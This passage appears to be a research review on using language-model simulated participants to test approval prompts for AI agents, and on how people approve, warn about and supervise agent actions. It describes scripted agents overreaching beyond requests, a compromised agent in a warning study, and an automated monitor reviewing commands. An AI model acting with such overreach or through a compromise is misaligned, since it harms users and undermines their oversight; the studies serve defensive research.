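| People | – | – | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

After the scenario about a beard was reworded, people's average rating of it rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's barely moved, from −3.90 to −3.82. When a campaign to release "wrongfully" convicted prisoners was changed to one to release "rightfully" convicted prisoners, people's average rating fell from 2.60 to −1.35, while GPT-4o-mini's stayed at about 3.8. Centaur did no better than the ordinary Llama model, despite its extra training on psychology experiments.

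The researchers conclude that models generalise by similar wording rather than similar meaning. Their results support this for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, but less clearly for Llama and Centaur, which changed their ratings about half as much as people did. All four models are old, and some of the new scenarios are deliberately strange, such as closing an elevator door on "an elderly mosquito". Current models may well do better. Still, a near-perfect correlation on familiar scenarios did not predict the failures on altered ones, and that problem applies to any model checked only on familiar material.

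Models can also react to differences that people would overlook. Lin notes that seemingly trivial changes to a prompt can alter a model's answers. Prompts A and B inevitably differ in length, punctuation and order as well as substance, and any of these differences could affect the simulated approval rate.

A team can check for both problems before it trusts a comparison. It could write several versions of each prompt that people would treat as equivalent, and see whether their approval rates differ as much as the rates for A and B do. It could also make a small edit that reverses the meaning of a key line, such as changing "includes raw invoice rows" to "excludes raw invoice rows", and see whether the approval rate changes. A simulation that fails either check isn't suitable for choosing between the prompts. If it passes both, the team still needs evidence that it responds to changes in a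 prompt about as strongly as people do.

### Choosing the model chooses the answer

Reasonable differences in how researchers set up a simulation can reverse its result. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Jamie Cummins used 252 combinations of model and settings to simulate 85 people who had answered questions about racial preferences and about whether the world is just. The two measures correlated at 0.26 among the real people. The simulated correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78, so a researcher could have reported a negative relationship or a much stronger positive one.

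The human correlation is uncertain because it comes from only 85 people, and its 95% interval runs from 0.05 to 0.45. The extreme simulations still fall far outside that interval. The simulation closest to the human result gave 0.24, using GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1 (temperature controls randomness). At a temperature of 1.5 the correlation was −0.18, and at 0.5 it was 0.00.

Cummins then reran part of the silicon-sample study by Argyle and colleagues with 66 combinations of settings. The original simulation had reproduced the pattern of relationships among survey answers with a correlation of 0.72. In the rerun, the correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. The best combination on this task had done worse than most of the others on the earlier task, so researchers can't rely on settings just because they worked in a previous paper.

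Better models and more elaborate simulated participants don't reliably close the gap between simulated and human answers. *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 12 well-established experiments and ran them with ten models and four ways of setting up the participant. The set-up strongly affected how closely the results matched human ones, but neither larger models nor simple combinations of several models consistently improved the match.

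This freedom could lead the invoice team to find a convincing difference where none exists. Suppose prompts A and B work equally well, but each way of running the simulation gives an estimated difference that is typically off by 5 points (one standard deviation). If the team tries ten ways and reports the one that most favours prompt B, it will report an advantage of about 7.7 points on average, nearly as large as the 8.3-point difference in the human experiment by Hossain and colleagues. The team could do this honestly, because it may believe that the run with the expected result was the one that worked properly.

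Fixing the settings in advance prevents this kind of selection, and reporting results from many settings shows the uncertainty. Cummins also recommends choosing the settings with one half of a human sample and testing them on the other half. In the data from 85 people, the best settings missed the correlation by 0.003 in the first half and by 0.381 in the second. With 500 people from the political survey, performance fell only from 0.88 to 0.80. The method therefore needs a fairly large human sample, which removes some of the savings from simulation.

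Refusals are another source of error. Bose asked a model to divide points between members of two groups. In one condition, it refused 23.8% of the time without a persona and about 2% of the time with one. The analysis software at first recorded these refusals as formatting errors because it did not recognise curly apostrophes. A test of an approval prompt involves data theft, so it could also trigger refusals. If the model refused more often when prompt B spelled out the danger, leaving those runs out would distort the comparison. So would counting them as clicks on Deny, because declining to take part in a study is different from stopping an agent.

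### Reciting famous experiments

Training leakage is especially likely for classic psychology experiments, because textbooks and websites describe their results. Bose used Solomon Asch's conformity experiment to separate recall from a general tendency in the model. In the original, a participant judges the lengths of lines after several people secretly working for the experimenter have all given the same wrong answer. Participants go along with the group about 37% of the time.

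Bose gave three open models a text version of the Asch conformity experiment. The models almost never conformed when the prompt described the experiment as a routine group task. When the prompt said it was a replication of Asch, gpt-oss-120B conformed 83.3% of the time, while two Llama models still did not. When Bose kept that label and added a persona that valued group harmony, the larger Llama model conformed 46.2% of the time, fairly close to the human rate. But its rate fell to 3.8% when Bose replaced the lines with invented strings of symbols.

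Recall of a specific text can't explain every result, because gpt-oss-120B still conformed 85.8% of the time on an invented task, compared with 96.7% on the original task with the same label and persona. The model may have learned the general outline of a conformity experiment, or the word "conformity" may have worked as an instruction. Bose tested most of the other effects on only one model, with one familiar and one invented scenario each, so the study can't show how common the problem is.

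An example closer to interface design is the default effect, in which more people choose an option because it is preselected. Peng, Gui and colleagues tested for it with organ donation, the subject of a famous paper on defaults, and with a choice of green energy plan. Their human participants showed a default effect for green energy but not for organ donation, while the twins showed a strong effect for organ donation and none for green energy. On organ donation, the twins matched the famous paper but not the people they were imitating. Similarly, a simulation of an approval dialog that preselects Allow could reflect published research on defaults and be wrong about how people respond to that dialog.

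Few studies have ruled out memorisation. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies comparing models with people, only one of which, by Hewitt and colleagues, used new scenarios. Its results show that memorisation can't account for every success. The digital-twin studies and Vivalt's forecasts have since added more tests on unseen material. A team should test its simulation on material as new as its own prompt, and keep terms such as "automation bias" out of the instructions, because merely naming an effect can produce it.

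### Why a model's explanation is weak evidence

A simulated participant's explanation of why it clicked Allow will usually sound plausible. Hullman and colleagues review evidence that such explanations can omit features of the prompt that systematically affect the model's answers. People also misreport their reasons, but researchers have spent years learning when human explanations are unreliable and how to detect it. They have much less experience with explanations from models.

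In one run of Bose's conformity experiment, where the prompt named the experiment, the model stated the correct line length and then explained that it was following the group's consensus. When the prompt didn't name the experiment, the model never conformed, even though the group gave the same wrong answers. The consensus therefore can't fully explain the behaviour, and only comparing the two conditions shows that naming the experiment made the difference.

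A simulated reviewer might similarly explain that it approved the invoice email because the recipient looked familiar. The team can test this explanation by changing the recipient and checking whether the simulated approval rate falls. That would show whether the recipient affects the model's decisions, but the team would have to make the same change in a human study to find out whether familiar recipients also reassure people.

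### Does prediction require a shared psychology?

Some critics think these errors are inherent to language models. Schröder and colleagues argue that a model learns which text tends to follow other text, so human-like answers to old experiments are no reason to expect human-like answers to new ones. They also cite a mathematical proof that no feasible procedure can use observations alone to find a model that responds as people do to every possible input.

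Lin identifies six fallacies in the idea of replacing participants with models. One is treating similar answers as evidence of a similar mechanism. Another is treating a model as a primary tool for revealing the human mind, when its output still needs corroboration from human data. Lin also argues that models lack the bodily, emotional and social experience on which human thought depends. In the invoice case, a simulated reviewer has no deadline to meet and no confidential data to lose. Crockett and Messeri, as summarised by Hullman and colleagues, argue that unrepresentative training data and the historical and structural conditions in which companies build AI tools limit how far results from simulated participants can generalise.

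The main reply is that a prediction can be useful even if it comes from a different process. Cummins notes that simulated samples don't need to share people's psychological processes, as long as the data reflect how people will respond. An ordinary statistical model has no human psychology, but it can still capture some of the differences between people. Peng, Gui and colleagues trained one on people's profiles and their answers to each target question. It needed answers from about 180 people before its predictions correlated with human answers as well as the twins' predictions did.

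This reply also makes the mathematical proof less relevant, because the proof concerns every possible input and the invoice team needs accurate predictions only for a narrow family of dialogs. But without a shared mechanism to rely on, the team needs a record of successful predictions on dialogs similar to the new one, because Schröder and colleagues showed how quickly accuracy can collapse when the meaning changes. The results must not have been available during the model's training. The record must also cover the quantity the team will use, which here is the difference between two prompts, because even small errors can bias an estimated effect if they vary with the condition, as Hullman and colleagues point out.

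If a company had tested 30 approval prompts on people, and a model had accurately predicted how responses differed between the prompts, the company could reasonably use the model to rank small variations on them. It would have much less reason to trust the model on a new kind of prompt, such as the first one that asks users to let an agent hire another agent.

A team may also want to know why one prompt works better than another. The summary in prompt B might help because it sits directly above the buttons, or because it says that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. Designers could safely shorten the summary if its position is what helps, but a shorter version might lose the benefit if the content matters. A correct prediction that B beats A would not show which explanation is right. To find out, the team would need an experiment with people that varies position and content separately.

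## What do people do when a dialog asks them to consent, heed a warning or approve an agent's action?

The invoice team can judge a simulated reviewer only if it knows how real reviewers behave. Hossain and colleagues cite several studies, from long before AI agents existed, of how people respond to permission requests from browsers, phones and websites. Felt and colleagues (2012) found that few Android users paid attention to, or understood, the permission screens shown when they installed apps. Böhme and Köpsell (2010) found in a field experiment that people tended to accept a consent dialog without much thought if it looked like familiar boilerplate. Akhawe and Felt (2013) found in a large-scale study of browser security warnings that a warning's effectiveness depended strongly on its design.

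A simulation would therefore be wrong if everyone in it read carefully, or if everyone clicked through regardless of what the dialog contained. People also pay less attention to a warning or prompt they see repeatedly, and this habituation can build up over days or weeks. Most experiments with AI agents last an hour or less, so evidence about longer periods comes mainly from companies' records of how people use their products.

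### Approving out of habit

Programmers who use coding agents answer many approval prompts. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of them (its earlier figure was 93%) but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. Rejecting a plan may only mean that the user wants a different approach, so the two rates don't measure caution in the same way. They do show that people who approve nearly every command still reject other kinds of request.

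To measure how many dangerous requests people let through, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This pattern is consistent with habituation, but testers who clicked through prompts quickly may have been more likely to reach the fiftieth, which would make the decline look steeper than it was for individual testers. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, and Anthropic used the results to argue for replacing most prompts with an automated check.

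That automated check is a useful comparison for simulated participants because it is also a language model reviewing an agent's actions. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Of the 116 it missed, the testers caught six. Unlike a persona, it is instructed to look for danger, but a simulated reviewer built on a similar model could still score much closer to 89% than to 13.6%.

Interviews suggest why people approve so much. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* often approved requests without much thought because they were rushing to finish something. Several others skipped or gave up on the reasoning an agent displayed because it took too long to read or contained too much information. How closely practitioners watched an agent depended on the risk and complexity of the task, their trust in the agent and the time they had.

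Supervision also varies with experience. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* describes an Anthropic analysis of millions of interactions, in which users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% by 750 sessions. People who keep using an agent for 750 sessions may have trusted it more from the start, so the comparison doesn't show how much individuals changed. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that, in the same analysis, experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They may have replaced some step-by-step approval with watching for trouble, which a test that records only clicks on Allow and Deny would miss.

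### Giving reviewers more information

Hossain and colleagues compared a log with a summary as part of a larger experiment on whether people make better decisions when a prompt contains more information. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. Each volunteer made 12 decisions about an agent working with email, cloud documents or purchases, and half of the requests were malicious.

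The conventional prompt briefly described the next action. The detailed prompt added the exact information the agent would pass to the tool, such as the file and recipient. The log and the summary, which correspond to prompts A and B in the invoice case, both added the user's original instruction and the agent's earlier steps.

| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension questions correct | Median decision time | Workload score |
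|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Detailed prompt | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Summary | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

Most of the improvement came from providing more facts. Unsafe approvals were 22.5 points lower with the log than with the conventional prompt, a much larger difference than the uncertain 8.3 points between the log and the summary. But reviewers took more than twice as long with the log as with the conventional prompt, and they rated the task much more demanding.

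A lower unsafe approval rate could mean that reviewers got better at telling attacks from ordinary requests, or that they became more reluctant to approve anything. Signal detection theory offers a way to separate the two. Let H be the share of legitimate requests that reviewers approve and F the share of unsafe requests that they approve. If z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it, then

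d′ = z(H) − z(F)

measures how well reviewers distinguish the two kinds of request. A value of 0 means that they can't distinguish them at all. From the rates in the table, d′ is about 1.26 for the conventional prompt, 1.60 for the log and 1.77 for the summary.

So reviewers got better at spotting attacks, but they also became less willing to approve requests in general. If reviewers with the summary had kept approving 91.7% of legitimate requests, a d′ of 1.77 implies that they would have approved about 35% of unsafe ones, not 24%. On this rough calculation, which pools the decisions of everyone who used an interface, about a third of the total improvement came from that reluctance. A simulation therefore needs to match people's approval rates for both legitimate and unsafe requests.

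When a violation depended on a connection across several steps, reviewers approved as many unsafe requests with the summary as with the log (7 of 30 in each case). Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single sentence may be too short to explain a chain of several files. The numbers are small, but this is a specific case for the team to check, because a model that can follow the whole chain might do better with the summary even if people would not.

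### Setting rules in advance

People would face fewer prompts if they could set rules before the agent starts work. Yan tested this idea with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised a scripted assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The person's requests required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond the requests, for example by reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

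One group allowed or denied each action individually. A second group made this decision for only ten actions that an AI model had flagged for review, which included all seven cases of overreach. The third group first set a standing rule for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. For each category, they chose whether the assistant should go ahead, ask first or never do it.

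The standing rules protected people less than individual approval did. People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, while people who had set rules blocked 39.6%. The adjusted difference was 20.1 percentage points (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). The rules group also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the AI filter, but this difference was not statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. In all three groups, the assistant completed most of the actions that people's requests required.

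Participants mostly put off the decision when they set their rules, choosing "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Under the "ask" rules, 199 of the 245 overreach actions came back to participants, who approved 133. Another 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules, so participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went through.

When an overreach action did produce a prompt, the rules group approved it 66.8% of the time, compared with 40.3% for people who decided on every action. Selection explains part of this gap, because anyone who had set a category to "never" saw no prompts about it, so the people who did see them were probably more permissive. But selection can't explain all of it, because the rules group still let more overreach actions through (60%, compared with 40%) when the count includes those that the rules blocked or allowed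 automatically.

The rules group approved more overreach even though it saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18. This doesn't fit a simple account of fatigue, in which fewer prompts lead to more careful decisions. The AI filter didn't make people noticeably more suspicious either. Participants in that group knew that the assistant would ask only when it was unsure, but they approved 46.1% of the overreach. Yan's experiment can't show why the rules group was more permissive. Perhaps setting the rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk. A simulation that assumed fewer prompts mean more attention would have predicted the wrong result.

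People's stated preferences were also a poor guide to what they later approved. Before the simulated day, participants read eight short examples and said whether the assistant should take that kind of action automatically, ask first or never take it. In 56 cases, someone in the rules group answered "never" to an example of an overreach action and was later asked to approve that action because of an "ask" rule. They approved it in 24 of those cases. Some people may have reconsidered when they saw the details, so the reversals weren't necessarily all careless.

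Choosing "ask" can also be sensible when someone doesn't know what the agent will try to do. Every action in the private information category was overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked the overreach without stopping anything useful. The participants couldn't know that in advance, and 23 of the 35 people in the rules group chose "ask". People in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, so a satisfaction survey would not have revealed the weaker protection.

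Claude Code users have made different choices about rules from Yan's participants. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost any code. These users are mostly programmers who have answered many prompts, whereas Yan's participants were setting rules for an assistant they had never used. The rules a simulated newcomer chooses may therefore poorly predict the settings people have after a few months.

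Yan's participants took about 11 minutes on average and risked no money or data of their own. Yan also decided what counted as overreach, and some participants may have welcomed the extra help. Among those who decided on every action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, though nobody had requested the call. Late in recruitment, Yan added people only to the rules group to bring it closer in size to the others. The difference was similar, at 25.0 points, among the people recruited before then, whom the software had assigned at random.

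### Which warnings people notice

People have no reason to deny a request if they see nothing wrong with it. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether 303 people would notice that an attacker had compromised the agent they were working with. Each person completed three realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or dealing with email, and saw one of three kinds of warning. From mildest to strongest, these were a disclaimer at the start, a small reminder beside every response, and a dialog that interrupted the person's work when the agent's output looked suspicious. After the tasks, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual.

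A risk was noticed by 8.6% of people with the disclaimer, 20.0% of those with the reminder and 25.0% of those with the interrupting dialog. These figures include people who answered "unsure". In the disclaimer group, 2.7% could correctly describe what had happened. The paper's method section gives the group sizes as about 100 people each, but its results section gives them as 183, 60 and 60. The five-point gap between the reminder and the interrupting dialog is therefore weak evidence that interrupting works better overall.

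The interruption helped most when people could check the problem easily. In the cover letter task, 6.3% of people noticed the attack with the disclaimer and 40% with the interruption. In the search task, the share rose from 9.8% to 50%. Checking took more work in the trip planning and email tasks, where the share rose only from 7.9% to 15% and from 9.3% to 15%. The invoice request is like these harder tasks, because the reviewer has to work out where the contents of report.csv came from. Telling the reviewer to be careful may do little unless the dialog also makes that check easier.

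People who missed the attack often trusted the agent more after seeing reminders or alerts, apparently because they took the warnings as a sign that the system was well protected. One participant said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". A simulated participant that treats every warning as a reason for caution would not reproduce this reaction.

People's descriptions of themselves did little to predict who would notice. Before the experiment, 75.9% said they often checked AI output, but they noticed an attack about as often as people who reported checking less (8.3% and 8.2%). Technical expertise didn't seem to help either. With the disclaimer, 6.8% of technical professionals noticed a risk, compared with 9.6% of other participants, but this difference is too small to show that expertise makes people worse at noticing risks.

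This is a problem for persona-based simulation. If a persona includes "I always double-check what AI tells me", the model will probably play a careful reviewer. Among the people in this experiment, that statement would have been almost no help in predicting whether they noticed an attack.

### Faster checking and false confidence

People who check an agent's work may still rely too much on its answer. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Confirmation bias is a related tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied both by giving 192 people difficult two-option questions about law, medicine and an artificial language. Participants could question a language model at length, and they knew it was usually but not always right.

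Participants got 55% of the questions right on their own and 71% with the model's help. They would have got 75% by always accepting the answer the model gave when the researchers asked it directly. They moved towards the model's answer less when it was wrong. The average shift would raise an undecided person's confidence in the model's answer to 82% if it was right and 69% if it was wrong. In a second experiment, people became more confident in a system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. Both experiments used models that are now old, and people may find a newer model's mistakes harder to spot.

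Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tried to design an interface that would make an agent's mistakes easier to find. The agent browsed the web to answer questions. In their first study, people working with it got the wrong answer in 10 of 12 attempts to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. The researchers then designed a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the supporting evidence.

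In the final study, twelve employees of a large technology firm tried both the original display and the checklist. Together they judged 48 answers with each, half of them incorrect. Accuracy was 72.9% with the original display and 77.1% with the checklist, a difference of only two answers. The reported averages imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 incorrect answers with either interface. The gain came entirely from the correct answers, of which they rejected two with the original display and none with the checklist.

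People correctly rejected answers faster with the checklist, taking about 230 seconds on average compared with 271 seconds with the original display. But they were also more confident when they wrongly accepted an answer, averaging 4.8 out of 7 with the checklist and 3.6 without it. These estimates are very uncertain because there were so few participants, and the interval for the difference in confidence only just excludes zero. A team that measured only speed and confidence would still have concluded that the checklist was a clear success, even though people missed just as many errors with it.

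People's confidence seemed to match their accuracy more closely with the summary tested by Hossain and colleagues than with the log. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a person's confidence, from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which is 1 if the person was right and 0 if not. A lower score means a closer match. The score was 0.143 with the summary and 0.164 with the log, although this difference could also be due to chance.

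The two designs may have had different effects because every summary in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues was correct, while the checklist in the other study repeated the agent's mistakes. If the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as complete, the person saw a green tick beside it. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing incorrect or incomplete summaries next. The invoice team should include such a case in its own test, because the software that writes the explanation in prompt B will sometimes make mistakes.

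People can also work hard at checking and still miss the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised agents whose work sometimes contained defects that produced no visible failure. They ran tests and inspected the results, but often didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed the defect. Some had useful evidence but misread it. Their confidence was about the same on every task, though their success at finding defects varied a lot. Counting clicks, opened logs or minutes spent on a page would therefore be a poor way to tell whether a reviewer, human or simulated, had understood the agent's work.

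### What a simulation would have to reproduce

Human approval rates vary between studies, so a simulation has no single rate to match. People approved 40% of the overreach in Yan's study when they decided on each of 18 actions, 55% of the unsafe requests in Hossain and colleagues' conventional prompt, and 86% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test. The studies differed in their tasks, their participants and the frequency of danger, which ranged from one command in a session to half of all requests. All three also used staged requests that could do no real harm. The team would do better to check whether its simulation responds to specific changes as people do.

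Approving without reading is the easiest of these behaviours to test. The team can replace one routine request with a plainly dangerous one, as Anthropic did, and count how many simulated reviewers refuse. If nearly all refuse, the simulation has left out people who approve without reading, who are the most important people for the prompt to reach.

Testing for fading attention requires a continuous session in which each simulated reviewer keeps a record of its earlier decisions. The same dangerous request could appear as the fifth prompt for some reviewers and the fifty-fifth for others. Reviewers who see it later should refuse it less often, as Anthropic's testers did. The prompts before it should look like ordinary work, since a long run of obviously artificial requests might alert the model that something is coming.

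The team could test for false confidence by adding a green tick that wrongly marks a requirement as met. If simulated reviewers behave like users, many should accept the error and report more confidence than reviewers who saw no tick. A model that compares the tick with the log and rejects it every time would be a poor stand-in for the user, even though it would be a good safety check for the agent.

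The gap between a stated preference and a firm rule may be the hardest behaviour to reproduce. Yan's participants mostly set rules that postponed the decision, and they approved 24 of the 56 actions they had earlier wanted to forbid. To test for this, the team could ask a simulated participant which actions it would never permit, then have it set its rules and later decide on individual requests. A model given its earlier answers may stay consistent with them, but withholding those answers would remove the history that makes the behaviour a reversal. The team could run the test both ways and compare each result with real people's choices.

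## Do simulated participants reproduce people's privacy and security decisions?

Someone deciding whether to approve an agent's action is usually trying to get something else done, and can't see the possible harm. Many older privacy and security decisions are similar, such as whether to enter a real name on a sign-up page. Researchers have spent decades studying how people make these decisions, so there are plenty of human results to compare with simulated ones.

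*How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) turned 15 of these human studies into a 30-test benchmark called SP-ABCBench. The researchers ran 12 models on it and scored each test from 0 to 100. When the personas contained only sex, age, education and income, the models averaged between 50 and 64 overall. The paper describes this as moderate agreement with people, but what a score means depends on the kind of test.

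### Attitudes, coherence and behaviour

Four tests measure attitudes. In one, simulated participants fill in a standard questionnaire about internet privacy, and software compares their average answers with the published human averages. A perfect match scores 100, and each standard deviation of error lowers the score by 50 points. If people averaged 5.5 on concern about data collection and the simulation averaged 5.8, a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation, the score would be 87.5. The average attitude score was 65.9, so the simulated averages were typically off by about 0.7 standard deviations or more. The score mostly doesn't measure how much answers vary between people. If half the people answered 1 and half answered 5, a simulation in which everyone answered 3 would score 100.

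Fifteen tests measure coherence, which is whether simulated participants' answers correlate with each other as people's do. For example, people who care more about security also tend to report safer habits. If the correlation between the two were 0.45 among people and 0.30 in the simulation, the score would be 70. The average coherence score was 59 but the median was 76, because simulations tended to either preserve a relationship well or lose it.

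The other eleven tests measure behaviour. They are the most relevant to approval prompts because most of them examine whether changing the situation changes what people do. One is based on a finding by Leslie John and colleagues that people reveal more sensitive information on a casual-looking quiz than on a professional-looking survey. Each simulated participant sees a screenshot of either the quiz or the survey and chooses whether to answer honestly, skip the question or lie.

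In this benchmark, "behaviour" means the option a model picks after being told to think step by step. In a test about admitting to shoplifting, the model just reads in its prompt that it has shoplifted. The people in the original experiments had real secrets and could answer without much thought. The benchmark also leaves out studies that need records over time, so it can't show whether simulated participants become careless after many warnings.

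### What a behaviour score of 56 means

To score a behaviour test, the researchers divide the simulated rate in one condition by the rate in the other, with the condition that had the higher rate among people on top. If r is this ratio, the score s, before multiplying by 100, is

s = 0.5r, if r is between 0 and 1

s = 0.5 + 0.5 × ln(min(r, 100)) / ln(100), if r is above 1.

The table applies the formula to some invented results for the quiz and the survey.

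| Disclose on the casual quiz | Disclose on the professional survey | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50% | 0.5 | 25 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 50 |
| 70% | 50% | 1.4 | 54 |
| 80% | 40% | 2 | 58 |
| 80% | 8% | 10 | 75 |
| 70% | 1% | 70 | 96 |

A simulation in which the design makes no difference scores 50. Above that, larger effects score higher, regardless of the size of the human effect. If 70% of people disclosed on the quiz and 50% on the survey, a simulation that reproduced those figures exactly would score 54, while one that produced 70% and 1% would score 96. According to the paper's appendix, some of the tests reward results closer to the published ratio, but the formula doesn't include that ratio.

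The researchers cite behaviour scores above 95 as examples of high agreement. Such a score requires a ratio of more than 63, and an interface change that made real people 63 times as likely to disclose something would be extraordinary. These scores may therefore reflect severe exaggeration, a common fault of simulated experiments.

Across all 528 combinations of test, model and persona type, the average behaviour score was 56.1 and the median was 51.5. The median corresponds to a ratio of about 1.15, such as 57.5% against 50%, so at least half of the results pointed in the same direction as the human ones. The average supports this, because reversals lower the score sharply. A simulation that doubled the rate in half of the tests and halved it in the other half would average only 41. The simulations therefore tended to get the direction right, but the original studies are well known and the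 models may have learned some of the results in training.

Neither figure shows that the simulated effects were the right size. An average of 56 could come from many modest effects, or from a few very large ones and many close to zero. Simulated participants who ignored every change in the situation would score only six points less. A better behaviour score would measure the distance between the simulated and human ratios, as the coherence tests do for correlations.

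### Simulated users who follow one rule

Li and colleagues also tried personas with more than demographic details. Some had an invented biography, some general attitudes to privacy and security, and some traits chosen for the particular test. A language model wrote all the descriptions, and small differences between them could change the results completely.

One test is whether people are more willing to give real information on a sign-up page that links to a privacy policy. With personas that described general attitudes to privacy, at most one of 100 simulated participants gave real information, whether or not the link was there. The rest gave fake or partial information. With personas written for the test, none gave real information without the link, and 79 did with it. The researchers say the second result closely matches the published effect, but the paper doesn't give the human figures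 that would show whether people reacted so strongly.

The personas written for the test may also have contained the answers, because the model that wrote them was given the situation each persona would face. For example, the paper's sample persona of this type, Marcus, accepts app permissions quickly when an app seems useful. His simulated answers about app permissions would mostly repeat the assumptions written into his persona.

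In the quiz and survey test, a design team could have used the same model and screenshots to support opposite conclusions, depending on this choice. With only demographic details, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 76, meaning disclosure was about 11 times as common on the casual quiz. With personas written for the test, it scored 1, meaning disclosure was almost 50 times as common on the professional survey. One of these personas gave not knowing who was asking as its reason for distrusting the quiz.

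Simulated participants' answers to an attitude question about shredding personal documents were also too uniform and too ideal. When the personas included general privacy attitudes, 461 of 759 simulated participants gave the highest answer on a five-point scale, and 125 mentioned practical obstacles such as not owning a shredder. When the personas were written for the test, 754 gave the highest answer and only one mentioned a lack of equipment.

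One explanation is that simulated respondents give too much weight to persona details that are close in meaning to the question, as *Answering the persona, not the person* found. A real person's answer also depends on many things that no persona lists. Similarly, *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* found that simulated respondents exaggerated the link between believing misinformation and sharing it.

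For the invoice team, the most likely result is simulated users who are too cautious. If its personas are described as valuing privacy, they may all refuse to send the invoice file under both prompts. Li and colleagues warn that simulated users often applied security rules too broadly, which makes them unreliable for finding where people will behave unsafely. A model can make the same mistake with a careless persona, turning a tendency into a rule that it applies everywhere. One version of Qwen3 repeated the claim "I share anything online without really thinking about privacy" across different questions.

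The researchers also report that some simulations reversed the "control paradox", Laura Brandimarte and colleagues' finding that people disclose more sensitive information when they can decide which of their answers will be published. This failure would matter for oversight interfaces, because giving people more control may likewise make them less careful. However, the appendix describes the score for this test as disclosure with low control divided by disclosure with high control, which would give the highest scores to simulations that contradict the human finding. Unless the description is wrong, the researchers may have counted successes as failures. They have released the simulated answers, so others can check.

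### Predicting one person's privacy choices

SP-ABCBench compares groups, but predicting an individual's choices is a harder test. *PrivacySIM* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) used the answers of 1,000 people from five studies of privacy and AI. It gave nine models each person's experience with AI, stated attitudes to privacy and, where available, demographics. The models then predicted that person's answers to seven to ten questions about sharing data.

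The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, exactly matched 40.4% of answers when given personal details about the person and 36.3% without them. Most questions had four or five options, so this is better than guessing at random. When the researchers also accepted neighbouring answers on five-point scales, the personal details made almost no difference. Accuracy was 62.7% with them and 62.3% without.

One of the five studies tested decisions similar to those in approval prompts. Participants trained an imaginary assistant by deciding which data it could share with which apps, such as whether a banking app could have an account password. They could allow or refuse each request permanently or until the assistant asked again. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 42.7% of these choices. Always predicting the most common human answer to each question would have matched 54.0%, but that method had an unfair advantage because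 it used other people's answers to the same questions and even the answer it was predicting. Still, a team that already has human answers to a similar prompt may learn more from them than from a persona.

People's stated attitudes to privacy often predicted their choices less well than their experience with AI did. Flemings and Annavaram attribute this to the privacy paradox, the common gap between what people say about privacy and what they do. They also found that experienced AI users were the hardest to simulate. They suspect that the models associate experience with willingness to share data, when these users may be more restrictive. If so, simulated experienced users would be too willing to share data, unlike the over-cautious simulations in SP-ABCBench. This would matter for approval prompts, because the people who use agents most also see the most prompts.

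Records of past decisions seem more useful than descriptions. Fawaz, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions*, had a model summarise a person's earlier answers about privacy, test the summary by using it to predict answers the model already had, and revise it. These personas predicted up to 87% of answers to new questions in one dataset. Across five datasets, they were 6 to 17 percentage points more accurate than a model with no personal information. The 87% isn't comparable with the 40.4% in *PrivacySIM* because the questions differ. Personas made from one survey also predicted the overall results of a separate survey a few years later, but were less accurate when the surveys were nearly a decade apart.

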